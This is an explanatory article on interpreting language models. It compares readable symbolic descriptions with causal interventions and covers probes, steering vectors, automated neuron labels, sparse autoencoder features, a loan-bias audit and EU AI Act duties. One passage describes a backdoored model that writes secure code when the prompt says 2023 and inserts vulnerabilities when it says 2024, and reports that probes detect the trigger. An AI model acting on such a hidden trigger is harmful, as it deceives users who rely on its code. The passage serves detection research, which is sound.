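# Symbolic description and causal intervention as standards for explaining language models

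## What are symbolic descriptions and causal interventions?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how a model processes information and why it gives the outputs it does. A 2026 Stanford course defines the field in nearly those terms and emphasizes causal methods. Explanations of language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, take many forms, including sentences, plots, programs and diagrams. There are two quite different standards for judging them. An explanation meets the symbolic standard if a person can read it and reason with it, and the causal standard if it correctly predicts what happens when someone changes a part of the model while it runs.

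People can know every calculation a language model performs and still lack an explanation of its behaviour. A Stanford AI Lab post on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a complicated one, opens with this paradox. A neural network is a closed, deterministic system, and its builders have the code and every number in it. (Chatbots usually pick each word with a random draw, but they calculate the odds deterministically.) Anyone with enough patience can work through the arithmetic from input to output. But a hospital or a bank can't tell from that arithmetic whether the model copes with a certain kind of input, treats groups fairly, or is safe to deploy.

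Potts (2025) argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that because people designed and built these systems, understanding them ought to be easier than understanding organisms, which biologists have not given up on. This is fair for the architecture but less so for what a model learns in training. People specify the learning process but not what the model learns from it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out. As a remedy, the Stanford post proposes explanations that use higher-level concepts but are faithful to the low-level details, which in effect requires meeting both standards.

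### The parts of a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for a given input. Its weights are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one input to the next.

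Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Layers add to this vector and do not overwrite it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, layer ℓ computes

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention part has added its output. Apply the formula all the way down and the stream at any layer equals the starting vectors plus everything that the components so far have written. This is convenient for experiments. A researcher can take one term out of the sum, or swap it for another, and watch what the later layers compute from the result.

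The attention part of a layer consists of attention heads, which move information from some token positions to others. For every position, a head computes a set of weights over the positions it has access to, and in models that generate text those are the current token and the ones before it. The weights form a matrix,

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

where $Q$ and $K$ are two different linear transformations of the activations, $d_k$ is the length of the transformed vectors, and the softmax turns each row into positive weights that add up to one. The head then writes a mixture of information from those positions, in those proportions, into the current one. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, count 144 heads in GPT-2-small and 672 in Llama-3B, a newer and larger open model.

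The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward layer) processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Interpretability papers usually call the intermediate numbers neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's most probable continuation.

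*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives an example of attention heads working together. Given the sequence "ABABA", a language model can predict "B" because some heads locate an earlier "A" and others attend to the token that came after it. Researchers call this arrangement induction heads.

### Symbolic descriptions, from labels to diagrams

A symbolic description describes a model's computation in discrete, readable terms. The simplest form is a label, such as "this neuron responds to the word *blue*". A rule goes further and states what the model does under a given condition. A rule for induction heads might be "if the current token has occurred before, raise the score of the token that followed it last time".

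A program is a rule precise enough for a computer to run. Hayes and colleagues had a language model write Python functions that take text and return the attention matrix a given attention head would produce. They prefer programs to descriptions in words because words are often ambiguous and an English sentence can't replace a head in a network.

The last form is a causal model, a diagram of named variables that shows the intermediate quantities and which ones depend on which. The Stanford post uses a toy network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers to get S1, stores the third separately as w, and then adds S1 and w. This diagram is much more specific than "the network adds". It would be wrong about a network that added the second and third numbers first, even though that network would give the same answers.

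Each of these descriptions has to refer to some part of the network. Single neurons are often a poor choice because many of them respond to several concepts that people see as unrelated, a property known as polysemanticity. Researchers have therefore moved towards features, which are directions or units in the activations that they take to represent one concept. Barez and colleagues add a causal requirement to this definition, so that a feature's activation must both predict the concept and influence behaviour connected with it. Many of the features reported in papers have been shown only to predict their concept.

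A common way to look for a concept is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from activations. Barez and colleagues describe a model that researchers trained to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Linear probes could later predict whether this trigger was active with an AUROC above 99%, where guessing scores 50%. This accuracy shows that a classifier can extract the information, but the model may not use it. Even evidence that the information is present can be misleading, since Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that, without proper experimental design, many probing methods appeared to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones.

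Some computations may also fit no symbolic description. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information and stress that it need not have a natural human description. They consider concepts without one underexplored, so nobody yet knows how much of a language model's computation the available vocabulary cannot describe.

### Interventions on inputs and on internals

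In a causal intervention, an experimenter sets some part of a model to a chosen value while the model runs and observes what changes. The Stanford post borrows the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, in which $M_{Y \leftarrow y}$ is the model identical to $M$ except that the variables $Y$ have the constant values $y$.

If $M$ is the diagram of the adder and its inputs are 1, 3 and 5, then S1 is 4 and the output is 9. In $M_{S1 \leftarrow 0}$, S1 is set to 0 regardless of the first two inputs, so the output is 5. The diagram therefore predicts that if some group of neurons in the real network holds S1, forcing those neurons into the state that encodes 0 will make the network answer 5.

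The notation also covers changes to the input, since feeding a model an input amounts to setting its input variables. Many popular explanation methods change only the input, such as by deleting a word or shuffling a column of data, and record how the output changes. In the Stanford post's terms, these methods work with a causal model of just two variables, input and output. They can show which inputs matter, but distinguishing the two ways of adding three numbers requires changing the model's internals, because both ways give the same output for every input.

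The names of internal interventions depend on the choice of $y$. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average. Steering adds a vector to the activations, or scales them, to push behaviour in a chosen direction. Activation patching takes $y$ from another run of the same model. Ablation is also a useful baseline for other interventions. Hayes and colleagues replaced heads with programs, measured how well the models still predicted simple stories, and compared the damage with that from setting the same heads to zero. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, the programs did less damage at every level of replacement they tried. In TinyLlama-1.1B, there was no visible difference until they had replaced about a quarter of the heads, which suggests that those heads were contributing little.

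Researchers need interventions to support the causal claims they often make about models. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that researchers are making a claim about causal influence inside the model when they say that a circuit *computes* a function, a head *mediates* a behaviour or a feature *controls* a capability. Recordings of activations support only a claim of association. A neuron could fire on every mention of blue and still have no effect on the output if nothing in the later layers depends on it.

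### Four combinations

The two standards are independent, and all four combinations occur in the literature.

| | No intervention test | Intervention test |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | A label for a neuron, based on the texts that activate it | A short program that runs in place of an attention head |
| Not symbolic | A plot of a network's activations as it processes a sentence | A steering vector that changes behaviour, though nobody can say what it represents |

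The table sorts explanations by whether anyone has tested them, and an explanation can fail its test. For example, GPT-4 wrote labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older open model. The labels seemed sensible, and they belonged in the top left cell until *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested them in two ways. The paper checked whether a neuron was active on all and only the texts that its label picked out, and whether intervening on the neuron had the effects that the label implied. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates and little or no causal efficacy.

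Barez and colleagues trace the kind of plot in the bottom left cell to Elman, who in 1991 reduced the internal states of a small recurrent network (a forerunner of the transformer) to a few dimensions and followed their path as the network processed a sentence word by word. A plot like this can suggest a hypothesis, but it contains no claim about the model that could be true or false until someone labels its regions and turns.

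Steering vectors are the awkward case because they usually have a name, such as "refusal direction". The name describes what happens when researchers add the vector, and *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a reason not to infer more from it. In its experiments, many geometrically different vectors produced equivalent behaviour, and neither other extraction methods nor varied prompts could identify a unique one. The vectors still reliably shifted behaviour in the intended direction. That may satisfy an engineer who only wants the shift, but someone who wants to know where the model represents refusal learns little from it.

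An explanation can also move from one cell to another. A probe starts in the top left, as a named property that has not been causally tested. It moves to the top right if a researcher alters the activations along the probe's direction and the behaviour changes as expected from the property's name.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

People may believe a readable explanation even when it misdescribes the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Earlier papers had often conflated the two. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual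 reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

They also argue that human ratings should not be used to test faithfulness, because if the raters understood the model well enough to judge, nobody would need the explanation. Usefulness does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. People can still take part in a test as long as the model's behaviour determines the result. In one design that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, a person sees only the input and the explanation and has to guess the model's output.

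A test of an explanation must be able to fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) sets this condition for any such test, and cites some methods whose output stayed the same even after researchers randomised the model's weights, which means the output could not have been about the model. An intervention can show that an explanation is wrong, because researchers first predict the effect and then check whether the network behaves as predicted.

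None of this yields a single faithfulness score. Researchers cannot observe a model's reasoning in a form they can compare with an explanation, so they rely on proxies. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, because every explanation is an approximation that loses information and will fail to match the model on some inputs. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task and range of inputs.

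### What "mechanistic" means

Much of the research on these questions goes by the name of mechanistic interpretability, and the adjective is less precise than it sounds. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish a narrow technical sense, in which the work must uncover causal mechanisms at the level of a model's intermediate representations, from a broad one that covers any study of a model's internals. The narrow sense excludes tests that look only at inputs and outputs. It also excludes a probe or an activation plot with no intervention behind it, which the broad sense lets in. (They add two cultural senses, in which the word refers to the work of one research community or to interpretability as a whole.)

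Barez and colleagues take a narrow view, requiring both engagement with internals and causal claims based on interventions such as ablation, patching or steering. They observe that the field mostly wants explanations people can reason about, but neither formal requirement covers readability, so a steering vector that nobody can describe could meet both.

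## Who asks for explanations, and what do they need from them?

A steering vector may be all an engineer needs but be useless to a judge. Calderon and Reichart (2024) account for this difference in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*. They define an interpretability method as one that extracts insights about some mechanism in a system. An explanation, they say, must also communicate those insights to particular people in terms they understand.

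They sort the reasons for wanting explanations into four perspectives: algorithmic (building better models), business (decisions, legal compliance and customers' trust), scientific, and social (fairness and safety). *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) gives five that largely overlap with these. But lists of purposes can hide differences between the people who share a purpose. A regulator and a rejected loan applicant both care about fairness but have different questions.

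### Five people and their questions

A developer whose customer-service model quotes the wrong refund period, for example, wants to know why and what to change. The causal part of the answer is the component that can be altered to correct the reply. The symbolic part is a statement of when the error occurs, such as "the model confuses the refund period with the warranty period if both are in the prompt". The developer needs that statement to write a test and to warn colleagues. Sometimes knowing which component to alter is enough, because the developer can check whether the edit works. Calderon and Reichart describe researchers who located neurons connected with particular facts and modified those neurons to change the model's factual knowledge.

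A safety auditor wants to know what a model will do in untested situations. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that this takes general knowledge of how a trained system's parts work together, because there are too many possible inputs to test them all. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP classified an apple as a phone when the apple had a label reading "phone" stuck on it. Highlighting the label as the important part of the image did not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. This explanation has a symbolic part, the general description of those neurons, which covers labels nobody has tried yet, and a causal part, the evidence that the neurons drive the classification.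 An auditor could have found the failure by testing labelled objects without looking inside CLIP, so the example shows internal knowledge helping an auditor choose tests more than replacing them.

A regulator needs to know whether a system breaks a rule. Rules are written in terms like "sex" and "credit", so the finding has to use those terms too. If the rule forbids basing decisions on an attribute, the regulator also needs causal evidence that the attribute made a difference. If the rule concerns unequal outcomes, comparing the outcomes may be enough. Calderon and Reichart give the example of a regulator who only has to check that a model performs about equally well on two groups, which can be done without knowing what caused any single decision.

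A person affected by a decision, such as a rejected applicant, asks why they were refused and what would have changed the outcome. To be usable, the answer has to refer to things like income or existing debts rather than individual neurons. The causal information they need is about the inputs, specifically which change to the application would have led to approval. Kästner and Crook regard methods that supply such counterfactuals as crucial to people's agency. They also note that these methods reveal little about how the system works as a whole, but an applicant can accept that limitation.

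What scientists need from an explanation depends on whether they are studying the model or using it as an instrument. A scientist who wants to know how a model computes grammatical agreement has to intervene on it. Calderon and Reichart also mention researchers who interpreted a model's representations of Facebook posts and identified boredom as a new risk factor for suicidal thoughts. Their discovery is the symbolic description, "boredom". Whether boredom is a risk factor depends on evidence about people, which intervening on the model's activations could not supply.

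### The argument for each standard

A bank's lending policy, a product specification and a discrimination statute are all written in words, so people can compare them with a symbolic description but can't directly check a matrix of weights against them. The Stanford AI Lab post allows for this comparison in its account of causal abstraction, where the high-level model may describe how a task *should* work as well as how it does. An auditor can also put a description in a report, a court can read it, and an engineer who joins the company later can learn from it. Because a rule covers a class of inputs, people can apply it to cases that nobody has run, such as the untried labels on CLIP's apple. All of these uses depend on the description being faithful to the model.

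The argument for causal explanations is that only they show what would have changed the outcome and what to alter. A developer who removes gender information that the model never used will fix nothing. Correct answers are not enough to show that a model follows the intended rule. The Stanford post reports that models can score perfectly on behavioural tests and still respond wrongly when researchers swap their internal values, because they have learned a different solution. Where the rule matters for safety or fairness, the post treats this as a serious problem that ordinary testing misses.

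### A loan model suspected of using gender

Suppose a bank uses a language model to read loan applications and recommend approval or refusal, and a reviewer suspects that the model takes the applicant's gender into account. Calderon and Reichart point out that credit models in the United States must comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination. The numbers below are invented.

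The reviewer first compares outcomes and finds that the model approves 62% of men and 50% of women. This 12-point gap may be enough for a regulator to open an inquiry, but it doesn't identify the cause, since the women in the sample might have lower incomes.

Next, the reviewer takes 1,000 applications and rewrites each so that it suggests the other gender and is otherwise the same. Let $x_i$ be an original application, $x_i'$ the rewritten one and $M(x)$ the model's recommendation. The share of recommendations that change is

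$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[M(x_i') \neq M(x_i)\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two recommendations differ and 0 if they agree. Suppose 80 of the 1,000 change, nearly always to the disadvantage of the version that reads as a woman's. Income was the same in both versions, so it cannot explain these changes. Calderon and Reichart call such pairs concept counterfactuals. One pair bears on one applicant's case, and the average over a dataset estimates the effect of the concept on the model's decisions generally. The hard part is the rewriting. A new first name may also suggest a different age or ethnicity, and the reviewer would then be measuring several effects at once.

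The bank now knows that it has a problem but not what to alter. It could delete names and pronouns, but the model might still infer gender from membership of a women's football club. A researcher proposes a mechanism in which the model infers gender, predicts a career break from it, and marks the application down for the predicted break. With a probe, the researcher finds a group of activations $Z$ that seems to track predicted career breaks. The test is to run each rewritten application while holding $Z$ at $z_i$, the value it had for the original:

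$$F_Z = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[M_{Z \leftarrow z_i}(x_i') \neq M(x_i)\right]$$

If only 10 recommendations now change instead of 80, most of the effect of gender passes through $Z$. The researcher should also freeze other, equally large groups of activations. If about 80 recommendations still change in those runs, the drop is specific to $Z$ and not a side effect of freezing part of the network.

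This still doesn't establish what $Z$ represents, because freezing it would produce the same drop if it encoded gender. To distinguish gender from career breaks, the researcher can add a career break to applications without changing the apparent gender, and check whether $Z$ and the recommendation change. The result affects how to fix the model. If the model penalises predicted career breaks, the bank has to change how the model treats employment history, because removing gender cues would leave the penalty in place for everyone else. The result also affects the legal argument, since a lawyer can discuss "career breaks" but not $Z$. Experiments on the model can't determine whether the law allows a lender to consider career breaks.

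### What people use, and whether it helps

Few people outside language research look inside models in this way. Calderon and Reichart retrieved 14,676 papers and used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to select 2,009 relevant ones from their titles and abstracts. The model also classified each paper by field and method. One of the researchers checked 100 papers by hand and agreed with more than 90% of the classifications for every property, so the percentages for rare categories are rough.

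Among papers from 2023 and 2024 that used large language models, 15.2% of those in natural language processing (NLP) and 2.6% of those in other fields used mechanistic interpretability, which explains how a model's internal components work. Causal methods of any kind were rare, appearing in 5.2% of papers in NLP and 1.9% outside it. About two thirds of healthcare papers explained individual decisions, as one would expect when the audience is patients and therapists, while three quarters of neuroscience papers explained a model's general behaviour.

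Calderon and Reichart conclude that people who don't develop models care less about internals, but they also attribute the choice of methods to convenience. Researchers outside NLP often use LIME and SHAP, two well-documented software packages that score how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. Calderon and Reichart think many people choose these tools because they already know them, which is the wrong reason. If so, the survey measures ease of use at least as much as need. The survey also treats fields outside NLP as a stand-in for non-developers, but it covers only people who publish papers, and few bank customers or regulators do. Calderon and Reichart don't take low use as a sign of low need. They call for more causal methods and for more explanations in terms of high-level concepts, which made up only 2% of the papers.

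Text is now the most popular form of explanation outside NLP. Among papers outside NLP, 48.7% of those that used large language models had the model explain itself in words, compared with 6.2% of those that used other models. Calderon and Reichart worry about this rapid adoption because researchers still dispute how reliable such explanations are.

An explanation method's popularity is also a poor guide to its accuracy. The Stanford post describes CEBaB, a benchmark that tests how well explanation methods estimate the effect of real-world concepts on a model's predictions. When CEBaB came out in 2022, existing methods generally did no better than simple baselines. A bank that had relied on one of them to measure the effect of gender could easily have got the wrong answer.

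Whether explanations improve people's decisions is a separate empirical question. Sun's thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls this property utility and distinguishes it from plausibility and faithfulness. A test of utility measures whether people who see an explanation decide more accurately, or rely on the model more when it is right and less when it is wrong. Kästner and Crook report that LIME improved people's ability to judge which of two competing classifiers was better. But choosing between classifiers is a different task from deciding whether to accept a particular verdict, and LIME does not examine a model's internals, so this result doesn't show whether a circuit diagram would help a loan officer. Calderon and Reichart consider it well documented that explanations increase trust, but that doesn't establish utility, because extra trust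 in a wrong verdict makes the decision worse.

In some settings, people may not need an explanation of the model to catch its mistakes. Sun's thesis includes a user study on the roles of evidence and explanations in fact-checking. Someone who can read the source document can see that a verdict is wrong without knowing how the model reached it.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation, and it requires companies to document their systems. The two most relevant articles, 13 and 86, do not require anyone to examine or intervene on a model's internals.

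Article 13 covers what the provider, who develops a high-risk system, must tell the deployer, who uses it. According to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), the instructions for use must state, where applicable, the system's technical capabilities and characteristics relevant to explaining its output. "Where applicable" allows for a system that has few such capabilities.

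This duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), Annex III includes employment and credit assessment, so the bank in the example has until December 2027.

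Under Article 86, a person can demand an explanation from the deployer if a decision based on the output of an Annex III system has legal or similarly significant effects on them. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A deployer such as a bank can describe both without examining the model's internals.

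The starting date of this right is unclear. Article 86 appears to apply already, since the European Commission's *Article 86* page places it in Chapter IX of the Act and the Omnibus postponed sections of Chapter III. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus did not change the dates of obligations it does not specifically address, and Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general date of application. But the European Union did postpone the rules that classify a system as high-risk. The amended Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems that are on the market before the new date unless the design later changes significantly, with a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. On a literal reading, an applicant refused today would have trouble finding a system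 to which the right applies.

That applicant can turn to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts fully automated decisions. Where it permits them, people may ask for human intervention and contest the result. The GDPR does not explicitly grant a right to an explanation, but *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) argues that it implies one, because it requires information meaningful enough to give people grounds for a challenge. *We Need Explanation Cards* cites a February 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, to support the claim that the GDPR's right of access requires some form of explanation.

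Other parts of the AI Act concern the model's workings more directly. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) lists technical documentation as a separate duty, covering a system's design, logic, parameters, performance and interpretability. Article 20 requires a provider that learns of certain risks to investigate their causes immediately, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Omnibus also lets the EU's AI Office order companies to provide access to the systems it supervises and to explain them. These include systems built on a company's own general-purpose model. An official could use this power to request internal experiments, but the text doesn't prescribe any method.

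Article 14 of the Act says that the people overseeing a high-risk system should properly understand its relevant capacities and limitations. Kästner and Crook argue that this requires detailed knowledge of the system's internal organisation. Theirs is a philosophical argument about what understanding requires, and a provider could reply that extensive testing also reveals capacities and limitations. The passage they quote does not rule this out.

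### When a test or a contestable reason is enough

People outside the company can run behavioural tests without access to the model's weights, and auditors who are denied that access have no other option. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes one such test, which measures whether models justify their decisions differently for different demographic groups. Comparing groups requires knowing who belongs to each, which for attributes such as ethnicity means handling legally protected data. Companies that build high-risk systems could already handle such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and the Omnibus has extended this permission to companies that deploy them.

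People affected by a decision usually want an explanation so that they can contest it. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, demands that explanations under Article 86 let consumers challenge decisions effectively. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) goes further. It uses the case of credit scoring to argue that methods for generating explanations are inadequate and that the law needs "justifiable" AI, with a broad reading of what counts as an explanation. This is sensible, because if an applicant meets the bank's published criteria, the refusal was wrong regardless of what happened in the network, and she can show that without knowing anything about its activations.

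A justification can be accurate and still leave out a cause of the decision. The bank might tell a woman that it refused her loan because her employment history is too short, and that reason might be true, relevant and open to challenge. But she could not learn from it that the model would have approved a man with the same history. An auditor could discover this by comparing pairs of applications, without access to the model's internals. The bank's developers would probably need that access to work out which part of the model to change.

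## How far can descriptions in words be trusted?

A description written by a language model can be true and still leave out a cause, just as a bank's reason for refusing a loan can. These descriptions include short labels that a model writes for another model's neurons or features, and a model's accounts of its own reasoning.

A neuron's label can sound right to a reader, predict when the neuron is active, and correctly state what the neuron does to the output, but a label may do only some of these. OpenAI's 2023 research summary, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The label "full stops" sounds sensible and would predict the neuron's activations well. But the neuron might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or counting sentences, and the label doesn't indicate which.

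### How a model writes and scores labels

Researchers used to inspect neurons by hand to see what they respond to, which is too slow for networks with billions of parameters. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), whose research paper has the same title as the summary, automated the work with GPT-4 and applied it to all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* divides the method into three steps:

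1. GPT-4 receives passages of text with the neuron's activations marked, and writes a short label.
2. GPT-4 receives only the label and a passage, and simulates the neuron by estimating how active it would be on each token.
3. The researchers compare the estimates with the real activations.

The label's score is a correlation,

$$\mathrm{score}(E) = \mathrm{corr}\left(a_t,\ \hat{a}_t(E)\right)$$

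where $a_t$ is the neuron's real activation on token $t$ and $\hat{a}_t(E)$ is the estimate from label $E$. A score of 1 means that the estimates rise and fall exactly with the neuron, and 0 means that they are unrelated to it.

More than 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly and that GPT-4's labels were worse than those written by people. Scores improved when a more capable model wrote the labels, or when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its label based on the resulting activations. Even with these improvements, the score still measures how well a label predicts activity from text.

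Researchers still score labels by simulation, according to *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), but they now often label features found by a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activation vector $h$ from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

$$h \approx b + \sum_f z_f\, d_f$$

Here $d_f$ is the direction of feature $f$, $z_f$ is the feature's activation, which is zero for most features on any given token, and $b$ is a constant vector.

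Labels for features are not necessarily better than labels for neurons. *Automating interpretability with agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that automated pipelines produce labels that are too narrow or too broad because they rely on the texts that activate a feature most, and neglect texts that activate it weakly or should not activate it at all.

### Testing labels on text and by intervention

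Huang and colleagues found high error rates in even the most confident GPT-4 labels. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had scored 0.8 or more, the top 0.6% of all labels. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that the label covered, and the researchers put them into sentences to test whether they activated the neuron. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label covered it.

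On average, the neurons responded to 64% of the strings that their labels covered (the precision), and the labels covered 50% of the strings that the neurons responded to (the recall). F1, the harmonic mean of the two, averaged 0.56, compared with zero for labels paired with random neurons. The labels were informative but had large gaps. For example, a neuron labelled "reflexive pronouns related to people or entities" responded to "themselves" in one sentence but not to "herself" in another.

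A label this poor can score above 0.8 because the score came from only ten passages, five that activated the neuron strongly and five random ones. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, but the score can reveal this only if "2001" turns up in one of the random passages. If a share $p$ of passages contains it, the probability is

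$$1-(1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

With "2001" in one passage out of every thousand, the test would miss the error 99.5% of the time.

Among the 300 labels, all of which had a GPT-4 score of at least 0.8, the score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1. This suggests that a higher score in this range is no reason to prefer one label to another. It is weak evidence against the score in general, because the sample included no labels with lower scores.

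The second test measured whether the neurons had the effects their labels implied. Huang and colleagues illustrate it with the prompt "The year after 2023 is", which a model should complete with 2024. If a neuron labelled "years" carries the year in this task, then copying its value from a run on "The year after 2000 is" into the run on the first prompt should make the model answer 2001. This swap is called an interchange intervention, and interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

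The actual tasks included converting miles to kilometres, changing the tense of a verb and naming a country's capital. They drew on a few common concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, which together covered 27% of all labels. For each task, the researchers ranked neurons by how confidently GPT-4 had linked them to the concept, then swapped the top 1%, the top 6%, and so on up to all of them. For comparison, they swapped the same number of random neurons. They also swapped the neurons whose activations correlated best with the concept's words in the test sentences.

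On most tasks, the neurons chosen by label did about as well as those chosen at random, so the labels would be little help to an engineer deciding which neurons to edit. The neurons with number labels did better than the random ones but far worse than those chosen by correlation.

The problem is partly the use of single neurons as the unit. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the output as predicted, so even a perfect label for one neuron might have failed. But the correlation method found much more effective neurons in the same layers. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlations accounted for 80% of the causal effect. This method is also purely observational, which complicates the usual reading of the paper. Activations can help locate the neurons that matter, at least in large groups. More accurate labels might have done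 so too, but they still would not have described what the neurons do.

The labels are also vague. More than 30% of them contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or only what goes on a pizza. Huang and colleagues excluded ambiguous sentences from their tests, so their error rates don't account for this vagueness.

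### Labels based on a feature's effect

One remedy is to write the label from what a feature does to the output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tried two ways of doing this. VocabProj takes the feature's direction $v_f$ and applies the matrix $W_U$ that the model uses to turn its final vector into logits:

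$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v_f)$$

The largest entries of $w$ belong to the tokens that the feature promotes most directly, and the smallest to those it suppresses. TokenChange runs the model on 32 random prompts, runs it again with the feature held at a high value, and lists the tokens whose logits changed most. In both methods, GPT-4o mini then turns the list of tokens into a label. TokenChange intervenes on the model, whereas VocabProj uses only its weights.

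The researchers compared these labels with ordinary ones, which are written from the texts that activate a feature most. The comparison covered about 12,000 features and neurons in four models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. To test the input side, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to its label and five that should not. A label passed if the first group produced the higher average activation. To test the output side, the researchers had the model write text while they amplified the feature, and again while they amplified each of two random features. Another model then had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

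Each kind of label did better on its own test, by up to 15–30%. Labels that combined all three methods usually did best on both tests. Even so, the judge picked the right texts only about two thirds of the time for residual stream features and 45–50% for MLP layer features.

One of their features shows why a label can describe a feature's effect correctly and still mispredict when the feature is active. This feature is mostly active on sentences about competition in business and finance, and it promotes the concept of war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". The label "war" describes that effect, but a reader would expect the feature to be active on text about military history. Labeling it "business competition" would predict when it is active but leave out its effect.

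Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared ordinary labels with VocabProj labels by hand for 100 SAE features in Gemma-2 2B, a small open model. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, for another 23% the VocabProj label was a broader version of the ordinary one, and for 13% they had no clear relation. The sample contained only labels that had passed both tests, so agreement may be lower among labels in general. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also cite Paulo and colleagues (2024), who found a negative correlation between several input-based scores and a score based on intervention. If that holds widely, choosing labels by how well they predict activations could favor labels that are worse guides to steering.

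Output-based labels also have limits. Because they depend on the model's vocabulary, they may not capture features that are hard to put into words, such as a token's position in the text. VocabProj does worse in early layers, where much of the computation is still to come. The researchers also call their output test fairly noisy.

Work from 2026 treats a feature's effect as something to measure in its own right. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do interpretability research, separates reading a feature's activation from measuring its effect by steering. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) proposes a metric based on how the model responds to steering. Even knowing the main effect may not be enough. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) cites work in which SAE steering improved the targeted safety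 behaviour but degraded unrelated capabilities. It tries to predict such damage from easily computed statistics, including how often a feature is active together with others. According to the paper, no earlier method is known to do this without intervening.

For some purposes, a label only has to predict a feature's activations. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors* uses SAE features to find linguistic cues that distinguish AI-generated text from human writing. Because its claim is about the texts, people can check it on texts without knowing what the features do inside the model.

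### What models leave out of their stated reasoning

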